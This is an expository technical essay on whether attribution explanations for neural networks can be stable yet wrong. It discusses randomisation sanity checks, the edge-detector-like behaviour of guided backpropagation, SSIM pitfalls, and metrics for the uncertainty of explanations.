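A bank could use the same comparison to test a confidence score for such notices. For each refused applicant, it would set the factors named in the notice to the reference profile's values and run the model again. If the applicant is still refused, the notice probably omits something important. A useful confidence score would be lower for those notices than for the others.

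## Can an explanation be stable and still wrong?

A bank that gave every refused applicant the same reason would have perfectly stable explanations. Retraining its model would never change them, because they don't depend on the model. When applied to images, at least one popular attribution method produces explanations that depend almost as little on the model.

### An explainer that ignores the network

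A classical edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training or classifier. If we present its output as an attribution map, every ensemble member and every dropout sample gets the same map for a given photograph, so each pixel has a standard deviation of 0. All the percentile maps are identical, and if we turn the map into a mask, every pixel's inclusion frequency is 0 or 1.

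The map would also look plausible, since objects have edges. It might score better than a random pixel order in a deletion test, because removing an object's outline makes the object harder to recognise.

Other measures of stability have the same weakness. *Max-sensitivity*, which Sarpong and Commey count among the standard measures, is the largest change in the map when the input moves by at most a small distance $r$:

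$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r} \|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|.$$

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines reliability as a score that falls as an explanation drifts after small changes, including updates to the model. An explainer that returned the same picture for every input would score 0, the best possible value. An edge map doesn't change when the model is updated, so it would also get the top score for that kind of change.

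### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that detect such explainers. The *weight randomisation test* replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new maps with the originals. The *label randomisation test* trains a second network on shuffled labels. That network can memorise its training images but does no better than chance on new ones. If the maps barely change in either test, they can't depend much on what the network learned.

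The tests used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Raw gradients and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps did not change in the weight test, no matter how many layers were random. In the label test they did change, but they still gave positive scores to most of a digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

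For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. When it did, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps of Inception v3 fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but with absolute values the maps stayed similar for much longer. This is because integrated gradients multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. For four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1), a black baseline and average gradients of (3, −2, 2, −1), the scores are (0, 0, 2, −1). Random gradients of (−1, 4, −3, 2) give (0, 0, −3, 2). The signs are reversed, but both maps are blank on the black pixels, so a white digit on a black background stays recognisable even in the map of an untrained network.

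### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation is so insensitive. They study a network with one convolutional layer, ReLU units and a fully connected output layer, all with random weights. They prove that if the network has enough filters, the guided-backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class we explain.

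We can see why from a single patch of the image, written as a vector $y$. A ReLU unit with filter $w$ passes a signal only if $w \cdot y > 0$. The filters that meet this condition point in many directions, but each has a positive component along $y$. When we average them, the components at right angles to $y$ cancel and the components along $y$ remain. For example, if $y = (1, 0)$ and the filters' entries are independent standard normal numbers, the filters that meet the condition have an average of about (0.8, 0), which is a scaled copy of the patch.

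The ordinary gradient multiplies each filter by a weight from the layer above. These weights are negative as often as positive, so the parts along $y$ cancel too and only noise is left. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signals, so all the remaining multipliers are positive and the sum points towards $y$. Repeating this for every patch redraws the image.

About a thousand filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Nie and colleagues extend the argument to deeper networks and to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region. Trained filters are not random, so a trained network filters out some patches and recovers only part of the image. But when Nie and colleagues showed a trained VGG16 network an image of a tabby cat, the guided-backpropagation map was almost the same for every class they tried.

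An ensemble of *untrained* networks with enough filters would therefore produce very similar maps. The spread would be small even though none of the networks could recognise anything.

### The most confident explainer

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro combined four uncertainty methods (deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect and Flipout) with three explanation methods and compared the uncertainty of the resulting explanations. They used guided backpropagation and integrated gradients on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and FER+ (faces labelled by expression), and guided backpropagation and LIME on a table of Californian house prices. LIME needed too much computation to use on the images. They concluded that guided backpropagation gives "useful and highly confident" results with any of the four uncertainty methods.

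For images, they based this conclusion on how the maps looked. In pictures of a truck and a surprised face, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant regions with little deviation, while integrated gradients gave scattered, noisy maps. But a method that mostly redraws the image will also give clean maps that vary little, so the low spread is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

Another of their experiments may show the same insensitivity. They computed maps for a face's true expression instead of the one the network predicted. They found that the maps hardly changed, least of all with guided backpropagation, and suggest that most of the sampled networks may have predicted the true expression, which would make the two versions nearly identical. But the maps would also hardly change if guided backpropagation ignored the choice of class, as it did for the tabby cat. Explaining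 an expression that none of the networks predicted would help distinguish between these two explanations.

#### Insertion and deletion scores

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also ran insertion and deletion tests, with one score per class instead of one per image. They ranked the pixels in two ways, by the mean of their attributions and by the standard deviation. For trucks, with an ensemble and guided backpropagation, the insertion score was 0.80 for the mean and 0.78 for the deviation. The deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.62 for the mean and 0.59 for the deviation. This table averages their results over the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

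| Networks and explainer | Insertion, by mean | Insertion, by deviation | Deletion, by mean | Deletion, by deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, guided backpropagation | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Ensemble, integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Dropout, guided backpropagation | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| DropConnect, guided backpropagation | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
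| DropConnect, integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Flipout, guided backpropagation | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Flipout, integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The two rankings do almost equally well, so the deviation seems to mark largely the same pixels as the mean. We would expect this if larger attributions also vary more. If a high deviation marked pixels that the map wrongly highlighted, removing those pixels first should have lowered the class score much more slowly. Ranking the pixels by their coefficient of variation would have better tested whether the uncertain pixels matter less, but Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro used that measure only for pictures and charts. They also give no scores for a random order, so we can't tell how much either ranking helps.

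With all four uncertainty methods, guided backpropagation does better on deletion and integrated gradients does slightly better on insertion, so the more "confident" explainer is not clearly the more faithful one. Dropout's lower deletion scores don't show that it gives better maps than an ensemble, because each uncertainty method has its own networks, and some networks lose confidence faster than others when pixels are removed.

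The same problem affects comparisons between classes. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that frogs generally get the best explanations and dogs the worst. With the ensemble and guided backpropagation, frogs have the highest insertion score (0.86) and dogs the lowest (0.30). But frogs have the second-worst deletion score (0.65), and dogs have the best (0.41). Perhaps the networks tend to predict "frog" when a picture is badly damaged, which would raise both scores whatever the map highlights. On FER+ there was no general pattern, and with Flipout the class score sometimes rose as pixels marked as important were removed.

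### Disputes over randomisation tests

Guided backpropagation fails the weight test, but later work has questioned that test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the weight test with a faithfulness test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat raw gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, all of which do better in the weight test.

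One explanation is that the weight test rewards noise. Researchers often compare the maps with the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. For matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\;\times\;\frac{c_2 + 2\,k_{AB}}{c_2 + v_A + v_B},$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the patches' means, $v_A$ and $v_B$ their variances, $k_{AB}$ their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants. Random noise has a covariance of about zero, so the second factor is close to zero as well. An explainer that returned pure noise would therefore get a near-perfect result. Raw gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them in this comparison.

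Another explanation is that a network keeps much of its old behaviour when its upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the layers above can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after the change. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for how often random weights let a weaker group of units outweigh a positive contribution from a stronger group of the same size. If the stronger group's activations are at least three times as large, this happens at most about 10% of the time. Some networks also have *skip connections*, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

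They still agree that explanations should respond to the network's weights. They advise using the test only to check whether the map changes, not to rank methods by how much it changes. Their faithfulness test has a weakness, because blurring removes texture and outlines, which almost any classifier needs. Adding an edge detector to the comparison would show how much of guided backpropagation's good result comes from the picture alone.

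The outcome can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) constructs tasks on which guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients do equally well in a modified version of the weight test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results depend on how researchers randomise the weights.

Even so, some researchers treat a larger change as a better result. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and computes a score of 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. It interprets a higher score as greater dependence on the learned weights, although pure noise would score close to 1. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomisation as a test of fidelity.

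Pure noise passes the weight randomisation test but changes on every run, while an edge detector's map never changes but fails the test. Reporting both stability and the test result would expose both explainers. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), which explains networks that plan delivery routes, gives separate scores for faithfulness, weight randomisation and stability across random seeds. Its three attribution methods were almost equally faithful, since the share of decisions that flipped when the top-ranked stop changed differed by at most 0.02. But they highlighted different kinds of features, so even a good faithfulness score doesn't single out one explanation.

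### Sanity checks for explanation uncertainty

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, adapted the randomisation tests to the spread of the maps. They reason that a correct explanation should have low uncertainty, so destroying what a network has learned should raise it. In their weight test, the standard deviation of the attributions should keep rising as they randomise more layers, starting near the input. In their label test, it should be higher for networks trained on shuffled labels than for those trained on real ones.

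They tried these combinations, where a dash means that they did not run the test:

| Data and uncertainty method | Guided backpropagation: weights | Guided backpropagation: labels | Integrated gradients: weights | Integrated gradients: labels | LIME: weights | LIME: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dropout | pass | pass | pass | pass | – | – |
| Housing, dropout | pass | fail | – | – | fail | pass |
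| Housing, DropConnect | fail | fail | – | – | fail | fail |
| Housing, Flipout | fail | fail | – | – | fail | pass |
| Housing, ensemble | pass | pass | – | – | pass | pass |

On the housing data, only the ensemble passed every test. With LIME, the ensemble's deviation was higher after randomisation but did not keep rising, which Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye counted as a pass. Flipout's deviation consistently fell as more layers were randomised. They conclude that dropout always passes, but in their results it failed two of its four tests on the housing data. According to the abstract, ensembles also pass with integrated gradients, but the table is blank for that combination.

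#### The passes on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye used SSIM to measure how much the maps changed, rather than checking whether the deviation rose. After they shuffled the labels, the mean map had a similarity to the original of 0.252 for guided backpropagation and 0.401 for integrated gradients. The deviation maps changed much less, with similarities of 0.510 and 0.894. They count all of these as passes, but they set no threshold for failure, and 0.894 is close to the 1.0 that an edge detector would get.

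The high value may partly come from how SSIM handles faint maps. For maps with values from 0 to 1, the constant $c_2$ is usually 0.0009. Take two patches with the same mean and unrelated patterns. Their similarity is 0.04 if each has a variance of 0.01, but 0.82 if each has a variance of 0.0001, because the constant then outweighs the variances. Two nearly blank deviation maps can therefore get a high SSIM even if their patterns are unrelated.

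In the weight test, the example maps for integrated gradients became almost blank, including the deviation map. If the colour scale stayed the same, the uncertainty fell as the weights became random, which is the opposite of what the test requires. A direct comparison of the standard deviations, like the one on the housing data, would have shown whether it fell.

#### Should randomisation raise the uncertainty?

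Contrary to the reasoning behind these tests, a bad network can have faithful explanations. If we replace the coefficients in the rent formula with random numbers, its predictions become useless, but multiplying each new coefficient by its feature still explains exactly how the new formula reaches its output. In an ensemble of random formulas, the attributions vary because the formulas differ, and each set of attributions is still faithful to its own formula.

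An attribution's standard deviation also depends on the size of the weights. In the small dropout network with two hidden units, the attributions had standard deviations of 1.41 and 1 at a keep probability of 0.5. Changing the output weights from 1 to 0.1 would reduce these standard deviations to 0.141 and 0.1 but leave the coefficients of variation unchanged. Random weights that are smaller than the trained ones can therefore lower the standard deviation even though the network has lost everything it learned. This might explain Flipout's results, but the paper doesn't report the sizes of the weights.

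Shuffling the labels may not raise the uncertainty either. Networks that memorise shuffled house prices will behave erratically on new houses, probably each in a different way. But strongly regularised networks could learn to predict the average price for every house. Their attributions would all be zero, so the ensemble would show no uncertainty. Those attributions are correct, because no feature affects the prediction, yet the ensemble would fail a test that requires uncertainty to rise when labels are shuffled.

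An explainer can also pass without finding a single relevant pixel. Let $e_i$ be the output of an edge detector at pixel $i$, and give that pixel the score $e_i f_t(x)$, where $f_t(x)$ is network $t$'s output. Across the networks, the score's standard deviation is

$$|e_i|\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the predictions. It rises whenever randomisation makes the networks disagree more, so this explainer passes, although all it ever highlights is edges.

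The plain edge detector still fails the tests, because its deviation is zero both before and after randomization. Failure is therefore a useful warning that the spread may not depend on what the networks have learned. An ensemble should pass more easily than dropout, because each member gets its own random weights or its own training run, while dropout samples all come from one network.

### Eight ways to score the spread

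In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller and colleagues apply a wider set of tests to the variance of attributions, which they treat as an explanation of predictive uncertainty. The experiments compare dropout with DropConnect and leave out deep ensembles because of the computation they require. The data are 11 measurements of wine quality and the MNIST digits, with 100 test samples in each of five rounds of training. The table gives the results for integrated gradients on six of the eight metrics, leaving out a variant of repeatability and a variant of agreement with the formula.

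| Metric | Better | Wine, dropout | Wine, DropConnect | Digits, dropout | Digits, DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity: how widely the variance is spread over the features | lower | 1.704 | 1.624 | 3.954 | 3.748 |
| Repeatability: rank correlation between repeated runs | higher | 0.967 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Feature flipping: predictive uncertainty as the top features disappear | lower | 1.119 | 0.891 | 0.749 | 0.503 |
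| Input stability: relative change after a small change in the input | lower | 25.9 | 35.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Rank improvement: whether an altered feature moves up the ranking | higher | 0.719 | 0.695 | −0.339 | −0.327 |
| Agreement with a formula for small random changes | higher | 0.916 | 0.994 | 0.548 | 0.992 |

DropConnect does better on most metrics, but the comparison is uneven. Schiller and colleagues used dropout in all the fully connected layers and DropConnect only in the final layer, where such a formula is most accurate. DropConnect's better agreement with the formula may therefore come from its placement. The drop rates also differed, at 10% for dropout and 30% for DropConnect on the wine data.

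The choice of similarity measure can reverse the conclusion about whether an explanation is stable. With SHAP and dropout on the wine data, repeated runs looked almost perfectly repeatable by cosine similarity (0.964), but their rank correlation was only 0.005. The two measures can disagree like this when all the entries are positive and about the same size. For example, the vectors (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a rank correlation of −0.5. SHAP also had the best input stability on the wine data, at 4.5 with dropout, compared with 24 to 26 for the three methods that trace the output back through the network.

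Rank improvement and agreement with the formula are both meant to show whether uncertainty is assigned to the right features. Across the wine samples, their correlations were only −0.11 to 0.09. Schiller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two metrics measure different things, and recommend using several. Feature flipping was also inconsistent, since attribution methods largely agreed on which wine samples scored well (0.821) but not on which digits did (0.036).

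The digit images are the clearest case of explanations that were stable but did not behave as expected. Repeated runs ranked the pixels identically, and small changes to the image had almost no effect. But when Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of small patches, which should have made those pixels a larger source of uncertainty, the pixels moved down the ranking on average. The researchers leave open whether the attributions missed the new source of uncertainty or inverting patches is a poor way to create one.
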